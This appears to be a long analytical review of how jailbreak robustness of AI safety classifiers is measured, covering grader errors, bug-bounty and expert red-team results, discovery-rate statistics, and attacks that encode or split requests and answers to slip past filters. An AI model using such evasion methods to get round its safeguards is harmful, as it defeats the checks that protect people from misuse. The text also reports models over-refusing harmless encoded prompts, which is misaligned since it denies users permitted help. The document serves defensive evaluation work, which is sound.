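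The grader refused to grade only 3% of answers, but these were concentrated where attacks worked best. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted every refusal to grade as a failed attack, the success rate under their strongest attack would have fallen by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. The strongest safeguard would have been unaffected, because it blocked nearly everything before it reached the grader. Evaluators should therefore report, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, how often the grader gave no verdict and what the success rate would be if all those answers were counted as failures or all as successes.

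Their grader was also inconsistent. They set it to give its most predictable output and sent it the same text twice, 6,474 times in all. In 17.6% of the pairs the two scores differed, and in 4.7% the grader reversed its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded. To reduce this inconsistency, they graded each distinct answer five times and took the majority verdict.

Majority voting doesn't help with a grader that is consistently wrong, so the two graders were also compared on answers that the first had not refused to score. They agreed on 78% to 87% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, ranged from 0.33 to 0.59, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Errors of this size could easily explain a gap of two or three percentage points between weaker safeguards, but not the gap between the strongest safeguard,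 which let 3% of attacks succeed, and no safeguard, at 74%.

### Comparing judges with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four published judges on 6,642 human-labeled answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. For one judge on one model's answers, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made the judge accurate.

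The study's title overstates how inaccurate automated judges are in general. People labeled only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals that make up most of a normal test. Because of this filtering, the study can show how often judges count failed attacks as successes, but it provides little evidence of how many successful attacks they miss.

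Judge errors are a more serious problem when an attack makes many attempts. One method sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a prompt and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100. In one of the study's comparisons, this method had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

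A panel of judges isn't a dependable remedy, because for several kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. The researchers had more success when they counted an attack as successful only if a judge called several answers harmful. This rule suits research on attacks, but it could hide a real jailbreak that works only once in many tries.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found the opposite error, with automated graders undercounting successes. One of the two researchers labeled 618 answers without seeing the automated verdicts and counted 494 successes, while the graders counted 402. The annotator agreed with 342 of those 402, so the graders had a precision of 85% but caught only 69% of what the annotator considered successes. These rates don't apply to ordinary answers, because the sample consisted mostly of answers on which the grader had contradicted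 itself or refused to give a verdict. The labels also weren't independent of the research team, though the annotator later relabeled some of the answers and gave 93% of them the same label.

Both studies used versions of StrongREJECT, a published grader that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. The first study used it to select answers, and the second used it to judge them. The grader appears to count too many successes in one setting and too few in the other, so researchers can't reuse a correction from another study. They need people to label a sample of their own results, including answers that the grader scored as failures.

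Annotators may also define success differently. Those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model had tried to comply, so a confident recipe that wouldn't work would count as a successful attack. For a safeguard against weapons, it matters more whether the answer would help the attacker, and only someone with expert knowledge can judge that reliably.

### Recovering the question from the answer

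Davis and colleagues propose a test designed to avoid false successes. Its premise is that a real answer should reveal what question it answers. They call the procedure a semantic reconstruction game:

1. A language model sees only the answer and writes the request that its content would satisfy. It ignores anything the answer merely repeats or refuses. If nothing is left, the attack has failed.
2. Another call writes five decoys, requests that resemble the original but ask for different information or a different outcome.
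3. For each decoy, a new call compares the reconstructed request and the decoy with the original, in random order, and picks the one that asks for the same thing. It can also pick neither, which counts against the reconstruction.
4. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction wins at least three of the five comparisons.

If the response is a real sourdough recipe, the reconstructed question should be about how to bake sourdough, and it should be chosen over a decoy about storing it. If the response is the general essay, the reconstructed question should be about bread in general, and the best verdict may be that neither candidate matches. The game could therefore, in principle, catch some of the undeserved successes in Anthropic's bounty program, but Davis and colleagues did not test it on reports from that program.

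They tested it with three language models on answers that people had already labeled. The table gives the average error for several types of answer, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (always wrong).

| Type of answer | Reconstruction game | StrongREJECT rubric | Plain yes-or-no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General refusal | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
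| Incoherent text | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Incomplete but complying | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Full and complying | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The game almost never labels a refusal as a success, but it misses a large share of the answers that comply. The other two methods miss even more of them. Its results also depend less on which language model is used. For the attack whose reported success rate had ranged from 6% to 88%, the game gave rates between 36% and 48%.

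Davis and colleagues also derive limits on how far the result can be from the truth. Let r be the share of answers from which the request can be recovered, after correcting for errors in the comparisons. Let α be the largest share of real successes that conceal the request, and β the largest share of failures that reveal it. Then:

(r − β) / (1 − β) ≤ true success rate ≤ r / (1 − α)

In their tests, α was about 0.40 for full answers and β was at most about 0.01 for refusals. With those values, an r of 42% could correspond to a true success rate anywhere from 41% to 70%.

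Missing some successful jailbreaks is tolerable when researchers want to show that a new attack works, because it makes their claim harder to establish. It is dangerous when a company tests its own safeguard, because each missed jailbreak makes the safeguard look better than it is. Davis and colleagues warn against using the game alone to certify that a model is safe.

The game also doesn't measure detail. A vague answer may reveal the question well enough to win, although it would score badly on a rubric. Because the first step uses only the answer, a coded answer that makes no sense without its prompt would probably count as a failed attack unless someone decoded it first. Davis and colleagues used judges with only 8 to 12 billion parameters and tested only single answers, so error rates could be quite different for stronger models or longer conversations.

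## Testing with human attackers

### Why a fixed set of attacks understates risk

A human attacker can keep revising a prompt until it works, while the attacks in a fixed set stay the same. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.5% of the attacks in a fixed set, and each new prompt a person tries is just as likely to be stopped. If each try succeeds or fails independently, the person has a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 tries and a 99% chance in 1,000. One person's ideas tend to resemble each other, which lowers these chances, but learning from failures raises them.

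*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. It used adaptive attacks, in which a program or a person tried prompts, scored the results and revised the prompts to suit the defense. Most of the defenses' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

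Two of the defenses are designed to keep a model focused on its user's request, so that it ignores instructions hidden in other text. The ready-made attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to each defense succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one defense and 178 on the other.

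Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in some settings, access to the model's internals, which is far more than customers of a commercial chat service have. They tested whether defenses could be broken and did not try to measure how hard it was. Their study is therefore strong evidence that a near-zero success rate on a fixed set of attacks does little to show that a defense is secure, but weak evidence of how hard a particular company's classifiers are to break. To estimate that difficulty, developers pay people to attack the classifiers.

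Developers can use fixed and adaptive tests together. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing against GPT-6 Astra to check that they no longer worked, then ran new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably favors Astra because these prompts came from attacks on earlier models. Attackers who adapted to Astra would probably succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

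### How a bounty is run

The results of a bounty program depend on who can take part, what they have to achieve, how much they learn from a failed attempt and how much they can earn.

Sharma and colleagues ran their program for two months through HackerOne, a company that organizes such bounties. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their availability, experience and ethical judgment. The participants included professors, professional red teamers and newcomers. About 183 of those invited were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

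Participants knew how the safeguards were built. They tried to find a single jailbreaking strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten target questions. The researchers chose questions that were not hazardous to read.

Participants learned which answers had passed the half-detail mark, but not the scores. For most of the program, they could also resubmit each report once. A real attacker would not get feedback from a grader.

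Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. That is modest pay for a scarce skill, and participants had little reason to improve an answer once it reached half detail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks.

The hours are an estimate because nobody timed the participants. The researchers divided the usage logs into equal short periods and counted each period in which a participant sent a message. With ten-minute periods, for example, someone who sent messages at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 would be counted as active for 20 minutes. This method misses time spent thinking or working with other software. The researchers therefore paid active participants $50 to report their own hours, told them that the payment did not depend on the answer, and used the replies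 to adjust the estimate.

Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours", which is close to the lower end of that interval. Sharma and colleagues warn that people may have overstated their hours, which would make the whole estimate too high.

### The 2025 bounty

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at half detail. The researchers also combined each participant's reports, since a real attacker could use several jailbreaks. The most successful participant's combined reports answered six of the ten questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers.

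Attackers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, which is good evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The result doesn't rule out that a universal jailbreak existed. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at random at a steady rate, finding none in that time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about one per 1,600 hours.

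The total also doesn't show how the hours were distributed. The average was about 26 hours per active participant, but in a later Anthropic program, one person spent 100 hours finding a universal jailbreak. If a hundred people each gave up after 26 hours, they would spend 2,600 hours in total without anyone reaching 100.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic then opened a classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from February 3 to February 10, 2025. The classifiers covered chemical weapons, and participants had to pass eight levels, each with one question. Participants saw immediately whether an automated grader had passed their answer.

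Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It described another jailbreak as borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

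| | 2025 bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 183 active | 339 who passed at least one level |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | About 3,700 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Target questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry for most of the program | Immediate, from an automated grader |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
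| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Immediate feedback probably made the demonstration easier for attackers, as Anthropic points out. Prize money may also have mattered. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Grading errors are an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic found that an improved grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

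Chance alone could explain why the demonstration found a universal jailbreak and the bounty did not, because a rate of one in 3,700 hours is well within the range consistent with the bounty's result. The two tests also used different classifiers, and Anthropic's announcement gives no refusal rate for those in the demonstration.

Participants who passed at least one level of Anthropic's demonstration spent 3,700 hours on it. Including everyone who tried it gives 13,960 people, more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. The discovery rate for the same universal jailbreak is therefore one per 3,700 hours or one per more than 10,000, depending on who is counted. The 3,700-hour figure is more useful, because most of the people who passed no level were probably just curious.

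During the demonstration, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged, which helped the attackers. In practice, a company could watch for accounts that repeatedly set off its classifiers and fix weaknesses once it learned of them. But a real attacker does not have to finish within a week.

### The discovery rate

Cunningham and colleagues needed a way to compare campaigns of different sizes, so they divided the number of weaknesses by the number of attempts:

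discovery rate = 1,000 × high-risk vulnerabilities found / red-team queries submitted

An attack that answers only six of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability, so it need not be fully universal.

The denominator includes only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. Cunningham and colleagues applied this filter because some people might have used their access for ordinary work. But the filter can lower the rate for stricter classifiers. A classifier that refuses more queries is likely to push more users past 5%, and all of those users' queries then count in the denominator.

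The table gives the published counts for the four systems. The last column is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
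| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rates fall from row to row, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust of the four. But all four intervals overlap heavily, and the final system's true rate could be higher than the best estimate for the separate classifiers.

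### What the small counts support

Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison of the systems is useful. If the separate classifiers and the final system had the same true rate, there would be about a 15% chance that the final system accounted for at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities. This suggests that the final system has a lower rate, but it falls well short of the usual standard of evidence.

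Cunningham and colleagues write that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt than the separate classifiers. Their counts give 2.1, but this rounding difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The same counts are compatible with any ratio from about 0.5 to 19, so the exchange classifier could be anywhere from about twice as easy to break as the older design to about 19 times as hard.

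Combining the three newer systems gives a stronger result. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand, less than half the rate for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance slightly under 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs, which all read the answer together with its prompt, are harder to break, but there is almost no evidence for ranking them against each other.

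All of these calculations assume that discoveries are independent, and they probably aren't. A participant may send hundreds of versions of one idea, and a single good idea can lead to several successful reports. If three people had found all 13 vulnerabilities in the separate classifiers, the evidence would be closer to three independent discoveries than to 13. The intervals in the table are therefore probably too narrow.

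Before testing the cascade and the final system, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. They raised the largest reward to $35,000, paid extra for answers at least 75% as detailed as an unguarded model's, and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions.

Better practice material and larger rewards should have helped attackers, which would make the later results more impressive. Smaller rewards for partial success might have lowered the number of reported successes, because a participant whose attack answered six questions had less reason to report it. Participants also no longer spent API credits (a prepaid allowance for using the model), which could have encouraged them to send more queries for each serious idea. The published figures don't show which effect was largest.

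The models the classifiers guarded also differed. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this had much effect on the comparison between the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

The fairest comparison is between the cascade and the final system, since both campaigns used the revised rules. If the two systems were equally robust, there would be about a 50% chance that the final system had at most one of their six combined vulnerabilities. So the data provide no real evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break, but they are consistent with the probe greatly reducing computation without an obvious loss of robustness.

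A convincing comparison would need far more data. If a new system had half the discovery rate of the separate classifiers, researchers would need about 2.4 million queries on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Participants in the last campaign sent about 114 queries an hour, so this would take roughly 21,000 hours per system. A developer could save some effort by testing both systems at the same time and randomly assigning participants to them, which would at least keep the questions and rewards the same.

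### How long discoveries took

Participants also reported how long they spent developing their attacks. Cunningham and colleagues give these times on different bases, so the figures in the last column of the table aren't directly comparable.

| System | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Published discovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 4 | 27 hours, average for those four |
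| Exchange classifier | 1 | 100 hours, for that attack |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 0 | 33 hours, average for all high-risk vulnerabilities |
| Final system with a probe | 0 | 30 hours, for the only high-risk vulnerability |

The paper also compares the quickest discovery on each system. The final system's took 30 hours, the longest of the four. This comparison favors systems with few discoveries, because the quickest of 13 attacks will usually be quicker than a single attack. The four systems could therefore show this pattern even if they were equally hard to break. For example, if discovery times on every system followed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the quickest of 13 would take 2.3 hours on average, the quickest of five would take six, and a single attack would take 30.

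Discovery times exclude the hours spent by participants who found nothing. The final system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, but all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system. The 30 hours approximate the time an attacker needs if they happen to try the right approach, and the 1,736 hours approximate the total time many people need to find such an approach. The upper end of the system's confidence interval corresponds to about one discovery per 310 hours, so the 1,736-hour figure is very uncertain.

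### Tests by experts

Bounty participants vary widely in skill. A government institute or a specialist company can instead assign a few experts to the test, who know many existing attacks and have built their own tools.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute also compared how well two leading models, released six months apart, resisted jailbreaks for biological misuse. Its testers needed 10 minutes to break the older model and more than seven hours to break the newer one.

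The two times measure somewhat different work. For the older model, the testers found and used a vulnerability that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. For the newer model, they had to develop a new jailbreak. The factor of 40 may therefore mostly reflect the lack of a ready-made attack on the newer model, and does not mean that inventing an attack had become 40 times as hard. Leaving a public attack unfixed is still a serious weakness, because a real attacker would exploit it just as quickly.

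The figure also rests on a single discovery time for each model. If discovery times varied as widely as in the exponential example, two equally robust models would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction in about 1 of 43 comparisons. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600.

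The institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test doesn't establish that an answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, called the time needed for an attack "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

He also gave figures that show how much results depend on the model and the type of request tested. For one model, a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours, so an average over such different cases would mean very little.

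In the bounty campaign against the two-stage cascade, participants sent 569,000 queries without finding an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that an automated technique had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak therefore shows only that its participants did not find one in the time they spent.

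### Newer tests of cyber safeguards

Most of the newer published tests concern cyber misuse, where an attacker wants a model to carry out a long task rather than answer a list of questions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes how the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours, the institute's researchers developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version.

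Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a bounty run with the security company Gray Swan. By June 5, 2026, participants in its public part had made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones and had more legitimate uses than most. None of the 2,000 submissions to a smaller private part succeeded.

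Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to one per 330 hours, so this result is weaker than the one from 2025. The public part also tested Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. Unlike a determined attacker, participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists all of these limits.

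The UK institute tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Its team took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to answer single cyberattack questions. About two days later, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute called these results interim and warned that the time it spent did not measure the safeguards' relative robustness, because it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks.

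Trajectory Labs used one strategy to make Opus 4.8, with safeguards like Fable's, exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Adapting the attack to the launch safeguards took five days, but the testers had developed it on an earlier version, so the total time was longer. They spent about five more days trying and failing to produce a universal jailbreak with an automated technique. Another group, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to make the model create ransomware and failed.

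Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker, built on a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7. It could split a task into smaller pieces, take up to 400 turns and go back after a block, which the bounty's participants could not do. It completed 5% of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This comparison is more controlled than a series of bounties because the same attacker worked on the same tasks. But Anthropic had used attacks from internal automated red teamers to train the classifiers, so Fable 5's result may overstate its resistance to different attackers.

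Counting successful jailbreaks requires agreement on what qualifies as one. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, states that the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Because "critical severity" is a different standard from "universal", this finding can't show whether the safeguards had improved since June. Bounties at least set the tasks and the passing standard before anyone attacks.

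### Expert hours compared with the discovery rate

The time experts need to break a safeguard comes closer to measuring what the safeguard is supposed to achieve. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. Its goal is to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. The system card's rough target is for the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. A rate per thousand queries can't show whether a company has met such a target, because an attacker can easily send many queries and needs only one good method.

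The discovery rate is also easy to distort. Suppose participants find one vulnerability in 100,000 queries, and one of them then runs a program that sends another 100,000 useless variations. The rate falls by half, although the safeguard hasn't changed. Recruiting many beginners would also lower the rate.

The time experts take to break a safeguard depends heavily on who the experts are. A team that has already broken one version of a system will usually break the next one faster, and a newly published attack can cut the time from hours to minutes. Davies said that his team's methods had become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. If attackers become twice as efficient while a safeguard becomes twice as strong, the time stays the same and doesn't show the improvement. Expert tests also tend to produce a single time, whereas a bounty draws on many people with different ideas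 and also records failed attempts.

Some companies now measure testing effort in machine time. OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by specialized AI chips), or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. GPU hours can't be converted into expert hours at a fixed rate. A large search that finds nothing is strong evidence that the safeguards work only if the same program would have found a known weakness in another system.

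Expert testing deserves more weight in judging whether a skilled attacker could break a system, as the two-stage cascade shows. Neither measure can yet reliably show whether a new version is better than the old one. A better test would have several expert teams attack both versions in random order, with the same questions and the same access. Each team would record all its hours, including those spent on failed attempts. If a team gave up after 40 hours, the analysis would include its result as "more than 40 hours", since leaving out teams that failed would make the safeguard look easier to break than it was.

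## Outputs disguised or encoded to pass a filter

In output obfuscation, an attacker gets a model to disguise or encode its answer so that a filter does not recognize the content, then turns the answer back into plain language.

Attackers can also hide the request, either by encoding the prompt or by using a reconstruction attack, which splits the request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Either technique may get past an input classifier, but an output classifier could still catch the answer, which would be in plain language. Attackers therefore often combine these techniques with output obfuscation.

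Anyone who recognizes a standard encoding or a simple cipher can read the disguised answer without seeing the prompt. If the answer uses an agreed code, the reader also needs the prompt, because it gives the words their meaning. Similarly, someone who hasn't heard the question can't tell whether "yes, twice a day" is about a medicine or a ferry.

| Technique | What the attacker hides | What a classifier needs in order to understand it |
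|---|---|---|
| Disguised input | The request | The prompt, and the ability to decode it |
| Reconstruction attack | The request, in pieces | The whole prompt, and the ability to reassemble it |
| Self-contained output disguise | The answer | The answer, and the ability to decode it |
| Prompt-dependent output disguise | The answer | The prompt and the answer, and the ability to connect them |

### What each classifier can see

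The argument for reading prompts and answers together has four premises:

1. An output classifier's score depends only on the text of the answer.
2. If the same answer would be harmful after one prompt and harmless after another, the classifier gives it the same score both times, so it must be wrong once.
3. A classifier that also reads the prompt has the missing information.
4. To use that information, it must be able to work out what the answer means.

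If all four hold, a classifier has to see the prompt to judge a prompt-dependent disguise reliably, but seeing it is not enough.

The first premise is true by design and the second by logic, but the second's practical effect depends on how common the innocent version is. If 10,000 harmless answers look exactly like one harmful one, an output classifier can catch the harmful one only by blocking all 10,001. But few disguises match harmless answers that closely. The quantities and order of steps in a long technical answer may look odd for its supposed subject, so the classifier can sometimes catch a disguised answer without knowing the code.

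The third premise usually holds, because the model normally learns the code from the conversation. It fails if the user taught the model the code beforehand by fine-tuning it, a service that some companies sell, because then neither the prompt nor the answer contains the key. It can also fail if the classifier reads only part of a long conversation.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because a classifier that lets encoded text through may have failed to recover its meaning, or may have recovered it and still classified the text as safe. In *Unread or Unenforced*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these failures apart in two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a probe on each guard's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless plain-text prompts, then applied it unchanged to the same kinds of prompts in 19 encodings. If the probe still worked,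 the guard had presumably recovered some of the meaning.

Only one encoding, a superficial change to the characters, gave good evidence that both guards had represented harmful content without blocking it. This happened with 8 of 100 harmful prompts for one guard and 7 for the other. The probe had appeared to work on 17 encodings for one guard and 12 for the other under an ordinary significance test, but much of this apparent success came from a difference in length between the harmful and harmless prompts. Correcting for length left six and seven encodings, and a stricter check left four for each guard. On real ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 prompts in 100, and the method could not show whether either had decoded anything.

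A classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards, so it may be unable to decode text that the model can. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic built the text classifier in its final 2026 system from Haiku 4.5. Unless fine-tuning improved the classifier's decoding, a stronger guarded model could write in codes that the classifier can't read. Zhang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Fairoze and colleagues (2026) that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. Fairoze and colleagues used this idea to defeat four commercial systems.

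### Blocking attempts to set up a code

Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block prompts that set up a code, so that no classifier would have to decode the answer. They also trained it to block any other prompt that would make the answer impossible to understand on its own.

Detecting disguised outputs this way depends on recognizing the setup, which an attacker can also break into pieces. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports, without giving success rates, that government testers got past early versions of its classifiers by using ciphers and by splitting harmful text up inside a larger context. One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. The testers could see the classifiers' scores and had internal documentation,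 so these attacks would have been harder for an outsider to develop.

The effect on honest users is also unclear. A teacher may want a cipher puzzle, and a programmer may define abbreviations for a model to use. Such requests are probably too rare to have much effect on the refusal rate over all traffic, even if the classifier blocks most of them.

### Flagging text that looks encoded

A defense that takes less computation is to flag any text that doesn't look like ordinary language. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes measuring the average number of characters per token. Language models store common words as single tokens but break unfamiliar strings into short fragments, so English might average four characters per token and encoded text two. The best thresholds for four models' tokenizers were between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token.

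Checking the number of characters per token can catch self-contained encodings, including new ones. It can't catch an answer written in ordinary words used as an agreed code, because that text has a normal number of characters per token. The check therefore helps least with the disguises that an output classifier is least able to judge.

Another version measures perplexity, or how improbable the text is according to a small language model. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter with a threshold meant to keep false alarms within 1%. The filter flagged 28.7% of jailbreak prompts and 26.75% of harmless ones. Seven of the ten attack types didn't rely on encoding or translation, so the filter was unlikely to catch most of them, but the false alarms alone would make it unusable.

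Harmless encoded text is common in programming. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a scanner for malicious instruction files written for AI coding agents. It wrongly flagged an average of 17 out of 1,500 harmless files (1.13%), and about 13 of the 17 contained encoded text in code examples or documentation. The false-positive rate among files with encoded text must have been higher than the overall rate.

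Most evaluations would miss this problem. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found no mention of encoded text in two standard collections of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. One of them is OR-Bench, which Sharma and colleagues used when setting their thresholds. Zhang and colleagues then gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then with disguised characters. The table shows how often the models refused.

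| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

When requests were disguised, Llama refused harmless ones just as often as harmful ones, while Qwen could still distinguish them fairly well. This difference doesn't show up in tests that use only disguised harmful requests, where all four models look safe and nearly equal. Each disguised request came inside a template that announced an encoding. For two of the models, the template caused most of the loss in their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the text inside it was plain.

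The tests measured refusals by small models, not classifiers, and a second encoding gave quite different results. With that encoding, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. The numbers therefore can't be applied to a commercial safeguard, but any classifier could have the same problem. A company may reasonably block all encoded text, but it should then count the harmless encoded text it blocks.

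### Decoding before classifying

Yang and colleagues' own system, DecipherGuard, tries to decode disguised prompts before Llama Guard judges them. It does not check answers, and it was designed for company chatbots that can't send customer data to an outside filter. A program checks for one standard encoding, translates one less widely supported language into English, and tries every setting of one simple letter cipher until the result looks like English. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama Guard on examples of the attacks, training only added parameters equal to about 0.06% of the model's size.

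One study applied ten published attack types to 1,879 harmful prompts, producing 18,790 jailbreaks. It used 10% of these for fine-tuning, 10% for validation and the rest for testing.

| Test | Llama Guard | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encoding, detected | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Letter cipher, detected | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Less widely supported language, detected | 32.7% | 76.3% |
| All ten attack types, detected | 57.65% | 94.05% |
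| 2,000 harmless prompts, flagged | 0.13% | 1.12% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Decoding alone raised the detection rate from 57.65% to 76.23%, and fine-tuning alone raised it to 92.31%. Adding decoding to the fine-tuned model raised the rate by less than two more percentage points.

The fine-tuned model must also have caught many disguised prompts that had not been decoded. Its overall detection rate was 92.31%, so even if it caught every prompt of the other seven types, it caught at least 74% of the disguised ones. It may have learned to read them, or just to flag any encoded text. The second explanation is plausible because every fine-tuning example was a jailbreak labeled unsafe.

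Harmless encoded prompts would have distinguished these explanations, but all 2,000 harmless prompts were in plain English. The 1.12% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to plain-English prompts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they didn't test attack types left out of the fine-tuning. The same harmful requests appeared in both the fine-tuning and test data under different disguises, which probably made the test easier.

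DecipherGuard scores 96.4% on a measure that combines two rates, calculated as the square root of the detection rate times the share of harmless prompts allowed. A guard that detected 98% of attacks and flagged 5% of harmless prompts would score slightly higher, at 96.5%, even though it would block more than four times as many harmless prompts. For a public service, the two separate rates are more useful than the combined score.

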